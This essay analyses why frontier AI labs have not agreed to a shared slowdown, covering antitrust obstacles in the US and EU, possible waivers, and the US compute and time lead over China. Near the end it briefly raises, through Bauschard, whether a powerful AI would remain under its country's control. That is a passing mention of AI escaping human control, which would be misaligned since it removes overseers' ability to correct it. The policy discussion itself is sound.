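The Sherman Act of 1890, the foundation of American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are particularly hostile to competitors who agree to limit what they produce. A lab may delay a model's release by six months on its own, but three labs that agree to do so could face prosecution or lawsuits from customers.

Good intentions may not protect labs from antitrust law if they agree to slow down. In 1978, a professional society defended its ban on engineers competing on price by telling the Supreme Court that such competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The court rejected this defence, reasoning that Congress had decided in favour of competition and that anyone who thought it unsafe should take the argument to Congress. Labs that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument as the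 engineers.

Even a public offer to slow down can be legally risky. In 2004 the head of Valassis, which printed newspaper coupons, told investors on a conference call that his company was prepared to end a price war if its only big rival would do the same. The Federal Trade Commission treated this as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled in 2006. A lab's promise to slow down if others do has the same form. Regulators would probably be more sympathetic to a lab trying to prevent a disaster than to a company trying to raise prices, but a cautious lawyer might still advise the lab's chief executive against being too specific.

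Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging". He asked the US government for a narrow waiver to let competitors discuss safety, and wrote that governments would have to permit these discussions but not join them. The EU has no equivalent waiver. Constantin explains that it abolished individual exemptions in 2004, and that the only informal safe harbour it has since offered for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability. Labs with an American waiver might therefore still be exposed to competition law in Europe, where they also do business.

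There are good reasons to keep any waiver narrow. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow it, and that the company was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. If every lab slows down equally, the leader stays ahead. Amodei himself cited as a benefit of coordinated pacing that developers could do their safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. The proposal may be sincere, but competition authorities exist to question such arrangements. A waiver could permit agreements about tests, incidents and limits on training while forbidding any about prices or customers.

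The United States already has ways to allow such agreements. Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the government can approve voluntary agreements between competitors and give the participants a defence against antitrust claims, as it did for medical supplies in 2020. A law that limited every lab's speed would avoid the antitrust problem, because the labs would not need an agreement with each other. Amodei's November essay includes speed limits and pacing among five principles for such a law, and companies are free to lobby together for one.

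Antitrust law therefore helps explain why the labs have no shared limit, even though they have agreed for three months that they want one. It doesn't explain how fast any individual lab moves, since OpenAI and Anthropic each paused alone.

### The lead as a limit

The second obstacle is Amodei's own rule that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If American labs are nine months ahead and Chinese labs keep to their present speed, the Americans can spend up to nine months on safety before the Chinese labs catch up.

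The rule is premise 2 applied to countries, taking into account how long the delay would be. Nobody can replace the American labs until their lead runs out, so the replaceability argument gives them no reason to hurry before then. Amodei's own figures imply that they have little time to delay. He puts the lead at rarely more than six to 12 months. If every new model had to wait 60 to 90 days, and each wait shortened the lead by its full length, the lead would last between two and six generations. It could last longer if Chinese progress depends heavily on copying American models.

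A company that slowed down by nine months would fall behind its American competitors long before it fell behind China. The American lead over China is therefore useful for safety only if all the leading American labs slow down together, which would again require a law or a waiver.

The lead is also shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei wants. To get that much time, the United States would have to lengthen its lead or persuade China to slow down, and his plan attempts both. He wants to maintain export controls, and Mowshowitz lists three bills he supports on chips and related exports. These aims conflict somewhat, because a country that is behind has little reason to accept a joint slowdown that keeps it there, especially while its rival restricts its chip supply. But the two governments have begun to cooperate a little, and Amodei welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline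 with China for reporting AI incidents.

Measuring the lead in months may also make it look too small. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that America's real advantage is that it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. As AI does more of the research, computing power increasingly determines how many AIs a country can assign to research and how many experiments they can run. It also determines how many AI workers the country can use in its economy or armed forces. A country with that advantage could lose a few months to safety work and make them up later, so Parrack thinks pacing may slow the United States little or not at all overall.

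Parrack considers how slowing down could go wrong. China might pool its chips in one project while America's remain divided among companies. If the United States had nine times China's computing power but split it equally among five companies, each would have less than twice as much as a single Chinese project using all of China's. Export controls might also fail, or the United States might misjudge its lead and lose it. These are reasons to monitor the gap closely while slowing down, and to keep the ability to speed up again.

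The rule also assumes that losing the lead would be disastrous. Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks how a marginally better model would give a country military domination, and why factories, energy supply and alliances would suddenly count for so little. If AI did become powerful enough to outweigh them, he asks, why assume the United States would still control its own AI? The less certain that control is, the more sense it makes to use the lead for safety work while some of it remains.
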